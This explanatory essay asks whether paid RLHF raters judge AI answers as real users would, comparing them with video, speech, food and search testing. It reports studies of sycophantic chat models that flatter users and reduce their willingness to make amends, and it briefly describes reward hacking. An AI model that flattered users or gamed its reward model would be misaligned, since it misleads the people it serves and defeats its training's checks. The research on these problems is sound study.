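# Do paid raters' judgments match what real users want from AI systems?

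## What raters are asked and what users do

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train and test them partly on human judgments. Many of those judgments come from raters, whom a company or its contractor pays to judge an assistant's responses, usually under written guidelines. Users come to the assistant with their own purposes. Developers hope that raters can stand in for users, because raters are available before a product launches, follow instructions, and can judge thousands of responses that no user has asked for yet.

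Suppose a woman writes that she walked out of a friend's birthday dinner after an argument, and asks whether she was wrong. One response assures her that she was right to look after herself. Another suggests that the friend may have felt humiliated, and offers to help with an apology. The rater comparing them sees her message, a page of guidelines and a queue of other items. The woman also knows what she left out of the message, and she has to live with what she does next. The rater may favor the apology because the guidelines ask for balanced advice, while she favors the reassurance. Or the rater may take her account at face value and find the reassurance kind, when she already knows she behaved badly and wanted help wording an apology.

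Experiments on real quarrels show why the difference matters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chat model. Some talked to a sycophantic model, one that flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and the rest talked to a non-sycophantic model. Afterward, those who had talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right than the others were, and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its responses more highly.

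### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard technique for turning human judgments into a model's behavior. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe it as a repeating cycle and observe that researchers have studied the algorithms far more than the labeling.

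1. The developer takes a prompt and has the current model write several responses to it.
2. A rater compares the responses under the guidelines. Each comparison leaves a preference label, a record that this person judged one response better than another.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the labels. This is a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, its prediction of how well raters would like the response.
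4. The developer trains the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly, then collects new comparisons and starts again.

A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the apology response scores 1.5 and the reassuring one 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the apology 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting it to reduce the penalty −log P for the choices raters made. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the apology and 1.31 if the rater chose the reassurance. In the second case, the adjustment pulls the two scores closer together.

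The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both does not change the result, so a high score does not mean that a response is good in absolute terms. The formula also uses the same function r for everyone. A 73 to 27 split among raters therefore produces the same fitted scores whether a minority hold different values or each rater wavers. The formula has no term for the person who sent the prompt.

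In step 4, the reward model scores many responses that no rater reads. An assistant trained heavily to raise its score can learn to give responses that score higher without being better, which is called reward hacking. Developers therefore usually penalize the assistant for differing too much from the model they started with.

### InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with the language model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors as raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose raters partly for agreeing with OpenAI's staff. In a screening test, the researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better,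 with a soft cutoff at 75%. They also graded each candidate's own answers to delicate prompts. Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary survey, and of these, three quarters were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

The raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts, roughly four in five of which came from customers trying OpenAI's models in a web interface. The guidelines asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but in the final tests they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the qualities the researchers said they really cared about. The same rater could therefore prefer different responses at the two stages without having changed their mind.

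Under the guidelines, raters were to decide borderline cases by asking which response they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. They had to imagine being the user with little to go on, since they could not see where a prompt came from or what the customer would do with the answer. At one point the researchers had raters mark responses as potentially harmful, but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

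The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two outputs. A separate group from the same vendors, who had passed no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the training raters and used them to predict the choices of the remaining fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate for these raters and 72.4% accurate for the raters whose labels they were trained on. The preferences therefore carried over well to other people hired in much the same way. The main result was also based on raters, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. None of these figures measures agreement between raters and the customers who wrote the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues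 acknowledge that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts".

The researchers also asked whom they had aligned the model to. They named the raters, the customers whose prompts they used, and themselves, since they wrote the guidelines. The customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. What a customer wants can also differ from what the people using its product want. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. The researchers claimed to have shown that the method can align a model to one particular group, but not that this was the right group.

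Developers have since widened the sources of feedback. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic reports that paid workers still do "preference selection", alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The training data also included text from other models, and the company trains toward values set out in a written constitution. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Meta has trained on users' emoji reactions. A model that supervises another model still needs some standard for a good response, so using models as supervisors doesn't settle whose standard they apply.

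### Ecological validity and reliability

Ecological validity is the degree to which a result from a test setting holds in the setting researchers want to learn about. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) brought the idea to language systems in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*. They treat it as a special case of external validity, the degree to which a finding carries over to other people, tasks and situations. According to *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, ecological validity requires participants who represent the target population, conditions that represent the real ones, and a task that draws on the same thinking as everyday life.

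The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a sensory cue and the object it indicates. Later writers broadened it to mean resemblance to "the real world". Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) argue in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* that this looser sense explains little, and that researchers should name the specific context they care about. This advice suits AI rating, where the claim that ratings are "valid for real users" is hard to test. A study could refute the more specific claim that ratings predict which advice people in an ongoing quarrel will still endorse a week later.

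Reliability is how consistently raters repeat their own answers and agree with each other. InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate is evidence of reliability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who doubt that some labels express preferences at all, show in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that reliable raters can still fail to measure what users want. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. A rater who always reads it as informative will score well on a retest but will have measured the wrong thing for a user who wanted support. Low reliability does limit how well raters can match users, since a rater who tossed a coin would match any user only half the time. But once raters do better than chance, their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they agree with users.

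### Six differences between a rater and a user

Raters may differ from users in age, language, expertise or values. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to learn from users directly. Raters may also disagree with the people who hire them. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early language-model study in which the researchers and their freelance raters agreed on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarization task. The researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small subset, so part of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the task.

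The prompts that raters judge can differ from those that users write. *Keep it real* recounts Brunswik's complaint about a "double standard" in psychology, where researchers sample people to represent a population but pick the stimuli and tasks by hand. De Vries and colleagues give a clear example of the harm this does. The need to help blind people partly inspired a large dataset of questions about images, but its makers collected the questions from sighted crowd workers, whom they asked to stump a "smart robot". A blind person may instead want to know what a label says. InstructGPT's prompts came from actual customers, which is much better, but they were over 96% English. Raters also skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear, which are the ones where they are most likely to misread the user.

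Users have a stake in the answer and know the background, while raters have to imagine both. Cheng and colleagues studied flattery in live conversations about people's own conflicts, and in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma and read a single reply. Flattery raised people's sense of being right by 62% and 43% in the imagined cases, and by 25% when the conflict was their own. It cut their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21% in the imagined cases, and by 10% in the live conversations. People may be harder to sway when the problem is their own. But the live study also used longer exchanges, and conflicts that the researchers had deliberately kept ambiguous and low in stakes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of whose problem it was.

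Raters' instructions and pay can both affect their judgments. InstructGPT tended to hedge, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because their guidelines told raters to reward epistemic humility. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Crowd workers work mainly for money, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, and tired or unmotivated people tend to settle for quick answers or click the same option repeatedly. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), seven annotators earned an hourly wage, while 40 others earned money only for each conversation that the client accepted. The researchers thought this may have affected quality, but they could not tell by how much because the two groups also differed in age,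 experience and access to feedback.

Raters judge an answer when they read it. Users can do that too, but they can also judge it after running the code, handing in the essay or phoning the friend they asked about. Even the same person may like an answer at first and regret it a few days later.

Raters judge the items they receive, while users give feedback when they feel like it. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a "Love" reaction. These reactions cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and users often leave them as a friendly goodbye. Although the reactions come from real users, they leave out nearly everything those users thought.

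In practice these differences occur together, so a study where raters and users disagree reveals little about the cause unless it holds some of the differences fixed. For instance, it could ask the person who had a conversation and an outsider the same question about it.

### Three targets

"What users want" can mean at least two things, their immediate approval or their later benefit, and rater approval is distinct from both. Rater approval is the judgment of a paid person following guidelines, and it is what RLHF on paid comparisons optimizes. Users' immediate approval is what they like at the time, whether they express it in a rating or by choosing one response over another. Users' later benefit is how well the answer serves them after they have acted on it, for example in a friendship, in an exam, or in a program that needs to still run next month.

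For many requests the three probably coincide. Someone who asks how to convert a file wants a method that works, and a competent rater can check it. Personal advice is harder to judge. In the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, both when they imagined the dilemma and when it was their own. So people preferred flattery even when the problem wasn't theirs, at least when they had been asked to take the user's side. The study's measure of harm, willingness to make amends, is limited because people reported only their intentions, right after the chat. Some people who feel wronged are also right, so their reluctance to make amends may not be harmful.

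Evidence over a longer period supports this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for three weeks and found that those who talked to a sycophantic model became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When offered a choice of response styles, most people picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood rather than because it gave better advice.

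Outsiders may sometimes judge what will benefit a user later better than the user does in the moment. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels in which a majority of forum readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. Eleven leading AI models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. Forum readers are not paid raters, and a majority vote can be mistaken, but these readers had nothing to gain from comforting the poster. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on users' immediate preferences can make sycophancy worse. A developer who replaced raters with thumbs-up buttons could therefore raise users' approval while giving them worse advice.

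## Laboratory and home tests of pictures, sound and food

Video engineers, speech researchers and food companies also ask test participants to stand in for customers. Some have repeated a laboratory test in a cafeteria or living room to see whether the results change. Pictures and food are easier to judge for someone else than AI answers are, because a participant can see that a video is blurred without knowing who will watch it or why.

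### How a controlled test works

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standard methods for testing pictures and sound. Its recommendation BT.500 covers television pictures, and P.910 covers video on the internet, phones and laptops. P.800 covers speech, and P.808 adapts speech tests for crowd workers, who listen on their own equipment. In a laboratory test, researchers control the lighting, the screen's calibration and the viewing distance, and they often check participants' eyesight and color vision. Participants usually watch 10- to 15-second clips for no more than half an hour in total, so that they don't tire.

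Pinson, Janowski and colleagues (2012) used a typical design in *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests*. Participants practiced on four versions of one clip, then rated 60 others made from ten short scenes. Each scene appeared in its original form and in five versions with the picture and sound compressed to varying degrees. Software played the clips one at a time in random order, and participants rated each one afterward as excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. The researchers asked them to judge how well the clip reproduced the picture and sound, and to ignore what they thought of its content.

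Researchers count "excellent" as 5 and "bad" as 1 and take the average, which is the mean opinion score (MOS). If six of 24 participants choose excellent, twelve good and six fair, the MOS is 4.0. For a 95% confidence interval, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and N is the number of participants. Here s is about 0.72, so the margin is about 0.3 points, and halving it would take four times as many people. The MOS would also be 4.0 if all 24 had chosen good, so the average alone does not reveal whether participants disagreed. It also treats the step from bad to poor as equal to the step from good to excellent, which some researchers dispute.

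### Changing the place and changing the task

Six laboratories in four countries ran Pinson and colleagues' test in ten settings. Six were controlled rooms, and four were public places, such as a cafeteria, a patio or a hallway, where other people went on talking and going about their business. Between any two settings, the scores of the 60 clips correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. That includes a cafeteria that closed unexpectedly after nine people had taken part. Lighting, background noise, wall color and native language had little effect on the scores.

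Public settings made the results less precise. Fifteen people in a controlled room distinguished about as many pairs of clips as 22 people in a public place, and by extrapolation the researchers recommended 24 participants for controlled rooms and 35 for public places. ITU has since relaxed its rules about where tests may take place. *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation* (Pinson and Janowski, 2014) describes P.913, which allowed flexible settings as long as researchers reported them. According to Fora Soft, a video software company, ITU withdrew P.913 in February 2024 after moving its content into P.910. Fora Soft also notes, in a guide to sample sizes, that the 2023 edition of P.910 required at least 24 participants in a controlled setting and 35 elsewhere.

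Pay also varied between the laboratories. Two laboratories hired temporary workers, while others used unpaid volunteers or gave participants movie coupons. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of pay, because the laboratories also differed in country and equipment. Still, the high correlations suggest that paid participants ranked the clips much as volunteers did.

Pinson and colleagues concluded that laboratory ratings accurately predict how people perceive quality where they will use a device. But Staelens, Van den Broeck and colleagues point out in *Lessons Learned during Real-life QoE Assessment* that the people in the cafeteria had received instructions and knew they were there to judge quality, just as in the laboratory.

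Staelens and colleagues added faults to full-length films on DVD, leaving the first and last 15 minutes intact. They asked people to watch one at home, without mentioning that the picture might go wrong. After the film, viewers opened a sealed envelope with questions about which faults they had noticed, in which scenes, and how annoying these were. Viewers at home noticed significantly fewer frozen frames than participants in a standard laboratory test. Yet when asked about tolerance, most said that freezes were unacceptable. The researchers' explanation is that a freeze interrupts the flow of a film, while viewers don't become absorbed in a ten-second clip.

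A laboratory test can therefore overestimate how many people will notice a fault and still fail to measure how much it bothers those who do. The evidence is limited because Staelens and colleagues don't report sample sizes in their overview, and they acknowledge that viewers may have forgotten some faults by the end of the film. Someone who forgot a freeze would answer the questionnaire the same way as someone who never saw it.

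In another experiment, the same team delayed the sound of videos relative to the picture. Professional interpreters translated the videos aloud as they watched, while non-experts only had to look for the delay. The interpreters knew that the sound might be out of step, but they generally missed the delay until it reached 240 milliseconds. The non-experts detected it much more often. The groups differed in training as well as in task, but training as an interpreter seems unlikely to make people worse at noticing lip movements. More likely, translating took up their attention. For the same reason, a user trying to finish a report with an AI assistant may overlook an awkward sentence that a rater looking for faults will mark down.

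### What viewers do when a video stalls

Krishnan and Sitaraman (2013), in *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior*, studied what viewers do when a video has a fault, rather than how they rate the fault when a researcher asks. They used data from Akamai, which delivers video for media companies, on 23 million views by 6.7 million viewers over ten days. Software in the media player logged how long each video took to start, whether it stalled, and when the viewer left.

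A plain correlation between stalling and leaving could mislead, because viewers with poor connections may differ from others in many ways. Krishnan and Sitaraman therefore paired each viewer who had experienced a problem with a randomly chosen viewer who had not, but who was similar in other important respects, and compared what the two did. This method removes the influence of the characteristics used for matching but not of unrecorded ones, and the researchers do not regard it as definitive proof of cause and effect.

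Viewers began to give up when a video took more than two seconds to start, and each further second raised the abandonment rate by 5.8%. When a video stalled for at least 1% of its length, people watched 5% less of it than similar viewers whose video played smoothly. Viewers whose visit ended in a failure were 2.3% less likely to return to the site within a week.

Viewers also gave up sooner on short videos, such as news clips, than on long ones. In matched pairs of a viewer on fast fiber and a viewer on a mobile device, the fiber user was more often the first to give up, by a margin of 38 percentage points. Presumably, people who are used to speed expect it. A laboratory participant's rating of a delay as "poor" doesn't show how long they would wait for a film they had chosen themselves.

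Behavior is also ambiguous. Someone may close a good video because the phone rang, or sit through a stalling one because no other site carries the match. Even after a visit failed outright, people were only slightly less likely to return, so a return visit is weak evidence that the previous one went well. Media companies also track these measures because longer viewing and repeat visits bring in more revenue.

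### Scores depend on what else is in the test

People tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale however good the items are, so someone who listens to ten good synthetic voices will often call one of them bad. Researchers call this range-equalizing bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured its effect in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started from an earlier listening test of 187 systems, including some recordings of human speech, and ran four new tests with only the best-rated 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems, with 200 native English speakers as listeners.

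In the original test, no listener gave the lowest rating to any sample from the top 11 systems. Listeners who heard only those 11 used it many times. One system's score fell by 1.28 points on the five-point scale, although its recordings were the same. Part of this drop may be chance, because the researchers picked systems for their high original scores, and they suspect that this system's original ranking was unreliable. But the largest drops in the other three tests were also around one point. Listeners still chose high ratings more often than low ones in every test, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

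The smallest test was much better at distinguishing similar systems. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, 25 showed a statistically significant difference in the new test, compared with two in the original. The ranking changed considerably, as the systems' average scores in the two tests correlated at only 0.42 and the scores of single recordings at 0.20. The two pairs that had clearly differed in the original test kept their order.

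Some arithmetic explains why agreement falls when items are close in quality. Suppose that two groups rate the same clips, and that each group's scores combine the clips' true quality with some independent error. If true quality has variance V across the clips and the error has variance E, the two sets of scores correlate at

V / (V + E)

With V = 1 and E = 0.04, the correlation is 0.96. If the clips are only a fifth as spread out, V falls to 0.04 and the correlation to 0.5, even though the participants are just as careful. Pinson and colleagues also found lower correlations when they recalculated them for clips from a narrower range. Scores in their full set ran from 1.05 to 4.58, nearly the whole scale, so the close match between laboratory and cafeteria applies mainly to clips that clearly differ in quality.

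The same study suggests that an MOS means little outside its own test. Two groups in France gave scores that differed by 0.47 points on average but correlated strongly across clips. Published scores for Google's Tacotron 2 speech system fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn against comparing these scores directly because the tests used different listeners, sentences and system settings, though they suspect that stronger competing systems contributed to the decline.

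Developers who use RLHF mostly ask raters to compare responses, which avoids the problem of a shifting scale. But Cooper and Yamagishi describe paired comparison as an extreme case of narrowing the range. If 73% of raters prefer one response, it may be much better or have a slight advantage that people notice only when they see the two side by side. A user normally sees one response and may be content with either.

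### Tasting in the laboratory and at home

Food companies mainly use two kinds of test. In a central location test, people come to a laboratory or a shopping mall and taste samples under controlled conditions. In a home use test, they take the product home and eat it in their own time. *Comparison of Home Use Tests with Differing Time and Order Controls* questions whether a small serving and short exposure can represent the whole experience of a product. A French study, *Measurement of consumers' liking for food*, identifies participants' low involvement in their answers as another weakness of central tests. One remedy was to give people a real choice and measure how willing they were to swap the product they preferred for the one they liked less.

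Where people try a product may have little effect on how they rate it. Yoon, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, tested an almond drink with 322 young Korean women and vegan ramen with 287. In each experiment, everyone rated the same target product on a nine-point scale, either on its own or along with others. Overall liking did not differ significantly between laboratory and home for either product. Across the whole almond experiment, location clearly affected only the rating for taste, which was 6.5 at home and 6.1 in the laboratory.

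The number of samples had a larger effect on the ramen. People who tasted only the target ramen gave it 7.2 on average, and those who tasted three or five samples gave it 6.4. In the laboratory, its score also ranged from 7.3 when people tasted it first to 5.4 when they tasted it fifth. At home, where people had at most one sample a day, the order made no significant difference. Yoon and colleagues let participants choose their group, and gave them a whole packet of ramen at home but a small portion in the laboratory. The home and laboratory tests therefore differed in more than location.

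For other foods, Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which the setting affected ratings of crackers, milk, chocolate bars and yogurt, and studies in which it made no significant difference for pizza or sparkling water. Most of the earlier research found some effect, often with higher scores at home. *Effects of Cognitive Style and Evaluation Context on Hedonic and Sensory Perception* found that people liked three of six café lattes significantly more in a real café than in a sensory booth. The café improved the scores of some drinks more than others, which can change how the drinks rank. Home testing does not necessarily make ratings less consistent. A study funded by the European Sensory Network (ESN) found no more random variation in home tests than in laboratory tests.

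Even in a natural setting, the questions people are asked can change which product they rate highest. Galiñanes Plaza, Saulais and Delarue (2022), in *Hedonic response sensitivity to variations in the evaluation task and culinary preparation*, surveyed 473 customers at a university cafeteria in Lyon, of whom 273 rated a pizza they had chosen and paid for. The kitchen served a homemade version on one day, a partly homemade version on another and a ready-made version on a third. The researchers randomly gave customers one of two questionnaires. One asked only how much they liked the pizza, and the other also asked them to rate its saltiness, tomato flavor and other attributes.

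Customers who answered the single question scored the homemade pizza highest. With the extra questions, its score fell and the partly homemade pizza scored highest. Comparisons between the pizzas are less reliable because each was served on a different day, and customers felt they had queued longer on the ready-made day. The comparison between questionnaires is stronger because the researchers handed out both versions every day. A rater who must grade an AI answer for truthfulness, tone and completeness is much like a customer with the longer questionnaire, and may end up with a different overall preference from someone who simply reads the answer.

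Liking can also change with use. *First impression versus extended usage* compares brief sniff tests of perfume with home tests and suggests that first impressions may be less reliable than the industry had realized. The appeal of a warm chatbot may also fade over repeated conversations.

### Why AI answers may be harder to test

Some faults in AI answers are as obvious as a frozen picture. A paid rater can tell as well as a user can that a reply breaks off halfway or is in the wrong language. Raters and users will probably also agree about a very good model and a very bad one. They are less certain to agree when a developer is choosing between two versions of one model, because the two versions' answers may be as close in quality as the top 11 speech systems.

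Picture tests separate the quality of the reproduction from the content, which is hardly possible with AI answers. Pinson and colleagues excluded one participant whose ratings correlated at only 0.09 with his group's average. When they interviewed him, they found that he had been rating the program instead of the picture and sound. He had misunderstood the task, but he was rating what most viewers care about. Users come to an AI for the content of its answer. That answer has no perfect original to compare it with, and two people who describe similar quarrels may need different advice.

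The earlier parts of a conversation also affect ratings. Cooper and Yamagishi cite research in which listeners scored the same speech differently when they heard it alone and within a paragraph or dialogue. The two sets of scores did not necessarily correlate. The effect could be larger for AI answers, because a rater who sees only the last exchange may reward a thorough explanation that the user already read two messages earlier.

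Developers also can't assume that a fault is harmless because users overlook it. A film viewer who misses a frozen frame has lost nothing, so a laboratory participant who spots it may be stricter than necessary. But a user who misses an error in a tax calculation still has to pay what the error costs, so a rater who finds it has judged the answer more accurately than the user did.

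## Paid search judges compared with people searching

Web search is a closer precedent for AI assistants than video or food, because people bring their own questions to a search engine, often in only a few words. Search companies have long paid judges to grade results under guidelines, and they also record what users click. Researchers have compared the two to check whether the results judges prefer also serve the people searching.

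Radlinski and Craswell observe in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (2010) that search judges struggle to judge whether a result meets someone else's need. Raters of AI answers have the same difficulty.

### How judges score a ranking

The standard method for evaluating search systems goes back to experiments at Cranfield, England, in the 1960s. Researchers fix a set of queries and a collection of documents, run several search systems, pool the documents these return, and have judges grade each one. Many of the best-known collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology grade the documents. TREC gives its assessors a written description of what the searcher needs. One description calls for information on repairs astronauts have made to the Hubble telescope, and excludes photos and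 lists of links that contain no information about repairs.

Suppose a judge grades three pages on that topic as highly relevant (2), relevant (1) and irrelevant (0). A common score for a ranking is its discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

DCG = Σ (2^rel(j) − 1) / log₂(j + 1)

rel(j) is the grade of the page in position j. The top of the fraction turns grades of 2, 1 and 0 into gains of 3, 1 and 0. The bottom is 1 for the first position, about 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third, so a page counts for less the further down it appears. An engine that lists the highly relevant page first, the irrelevant one second and the relevant one third scores 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 1/2 = 3.5. One that lists the irrelevant page first, the relevant one second and the highly relevant one third scores 0 + 0.63 + 1.5 = 2.13. The best possible order scores 3.63. Dividing each engine's score by that maximum gives its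 normalized score, NDCG, which is 0.96 for the first engine and 0.59 for the second. Researchers then average NDCG over thousands of queries.

The formula is based on guesses about users. It counts one highly relevant page as worth three relevant ones, and it halves a page's value when the page drops from first place to third. It also scores each page separately, so facts that appear on two pages count twice.

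Many older experiments used mean average precision (MAP), which treats each page as either relevant or irrelevant. For each query, researchers calculate the share of results so far that are relevant at each relevant page. They then average these shares, counting zero for any relevant page the engine missed, to get the query's average precision. For the first engine above, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so its average precision is 0.83. MAP is the mean of average precision over all queries.

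### Experiments on whether better scores help people

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, asked 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search old *Financial Times* articles. On one topic, for example, they had 20 minutes to find as many countries as possible that imported Cuban sugar. Each person used the same interface to search three topics with a basic ranking formula and three with a newer one. The newer formula had raised average precision by 81% on topics from earlier years, and raised it by 18% on the six topics in the experiment.

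People found 39% of the correct answers with the newer formula and 33% with the basic one. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic. On another topic, about countries with declining birth rates, the judged score more than quadrupled but people did no better. Hersh and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of evaluation give different results. But people's average relative gain was also 18%. The experiment, with 24 people and six topics, was too small to show whether that gain was real, so it is weak evidence that better scores don't help.

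Turpin and Hersh ran a follow-up in 2001 in which 24 people used two search systems to look for answers to six factual questions. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues report in *The Good and the Bad System* that the systems had MAP scores of 0.27 and 0.35, and that people answered about as many questions with either. Turpin and Scholer (2006) tested a much wider range of scores in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*. They constructed lists of results with MAP scores from 0.55 to 0.95 for 30 people to use in searching 50 topics. Lists with higher scores did not help people find a first relevant document significantly faster, and helped only a little when people had five minutes to find as many relevant documents as they could.

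Al-Maskari and colleagues got a more favorable result in 2008. For each of 56 topics, they picked the engines with the highest and lowest judged scores from a set of three. The 56 students in the analysis each searched eight topics for seven minutes per topic, four with the better engine and four with the worse, without knowing which was which. With the better engine, they saved 3.4 relevant documents per topic, compared with 2.2, and found the first one after 1.5 minutes instead of 1.8. They were also slightly more satisfied with it (2.3 compared with 2.0 on a four-point scale).

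This experiment made a difference easier to find because the engines were far apart in quality, with average precision of 0.20 for the better ones and 0.05 for the worse ones. On the quarter of topics where the engines were closest, people did not save significantly more relevant documents with the better one. The researchers also counted a saved document only if TREC's assessors had judged it relevant, so their judgments helped determine both people's measured success and the engines' measured quality. When the researchers counted every saved document, people still saved more with the better engine overall (5.3 versus 4.0), but the pattern was less consistent in smaller groups of topics.

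Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, showed crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the top ten results from two systems side by side and asked which ranking they preferred. To catch careless workers, they included pairs in which one ranking was for an entirely different topic, and they discarded everyone who got these wrong. The remaining 296 workers' majority choice matched NDCG in 65% of 247 comparisons and contradicted it in 27%. The rest were ties. Agreement was 72% when one of the rankings contained no relevant pages and 58% when both contained some. For pairs in which both did, counting the relevant pages in the top ten matched the workers' choice 49% of the time and contradicted it 42% of the time.

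For questions about AI assistants, the people Sanderson and colleagues call users count as raters, because they earned eight cents for five comparisons and had to imagine needing the information. The experiment therefore shows that one group of paid people can predict another group's preferences fairly well. The researchers acknowledge that such preferences don't establish whether anyone would be more satisfied or complete a task more effectively. Some workers said they preferred a ranking because it had fewer advertisements, dead links or repeated pages, which relevance grades leave out.

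### Why judged scores and search success can differ

People can make up for a poor search engine by working harder. Smith and Kantor's *User Adaptation* reports that in Turpin and Hersh's question-answering experiment, people with the worse system entered three times as many queries to achieve similar success. Smith and Kantor tested this directly by secretly degrading Google for some of their 36 participants. One group saw lists that began at result 300, presented as if it were result 1. This group entered queries faster and recognized a larger share of the few good sources that appeared.

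The number of good sources they found and the time they took did not differ significantly from those of a control group. But they found an estimated 0.6 or so fewer good sources per search, when the average was 1.7, and a larger share of the sources they chose were bad, so the experiment may have missed a real loss. Even without such a loss, people who need more effort to reach the same result get worse service, and measuring only success leaves out that effort.

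The score may also be a poor fit for the task. MAP rewards an engine for finding every relevant document, which doesn't help someone who needs only one. In *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation*, Scholer and Turpin therefore varied the grade of only the first result and kept the other nine grades the same. Participants had to imagine that their boss urgently needed information, and to save one useful document as quickly as possible. In a 2012 talk, *The Psychophysics of Search*, Scholer reported that the median time fell from 90 seconds with an irrelevant first result to 81 with a relevant one and 71 with a highly relevant one. So the judges' grades predicted how quickly people finished once the score matched the task, though the improvement from irrelevant to merely relevant was not clearly distinguishable from chance. TREC's rules count a document as relevant if any part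 of it would belong in a report on the topic, and such documents can be nearly useless to a searcher.

People also have different standards. Scholer classed some participants as generous because they accepted most of the documents that TREC's assessors had rejected. A relevant first result saved generous participants only about three seconds, which may have been chance, but saved stricter participants about 16 seconds. When participants and assessors disagree, the assessors are sometimes wrong. On one topic, nearly all participants rejected six of ten documents that the assessors had marked relevant. The researchers found that at least five of the assessors' grades on that topic contradicted its written description.

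### Letting clicks decide between two rankings

Clicks come from people with real needs, but they are hard to interpret on their own. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked people's eyes as they searched and compared their clicks with judges' grades. Clicks were biased, so a click did not reliably show that a page was relevant, but on average clicks were reasonably accurate evidence that someone preferred one result to another.

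Interleaving uses clicks in this comparative way. The engine mixes two rankings into one list, much as two captains pick teams for a friendly game:

1. A coin toss decides which ranking picks first. It adds its top result to the list.
2. The other ranking adds its highest result that is not yet on the list.
3. The toss and the two picks repeat until the list is full.
4. The user sees an ordinary page of results. The ranking that contributed more of the results the user clicked wins that search, and equal numbers are a tie.

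Suppose ranking A begins with pages p and q, and ranking B with q and s. If A wins the first toss, it adds p and B adds q. If the user clicks only q, the click counts for B, although A also includes q. B may go first on another search, so this kind of luck evens out. Both rankings are compared on the same user and query and, over many searches, get the same share of top positions.

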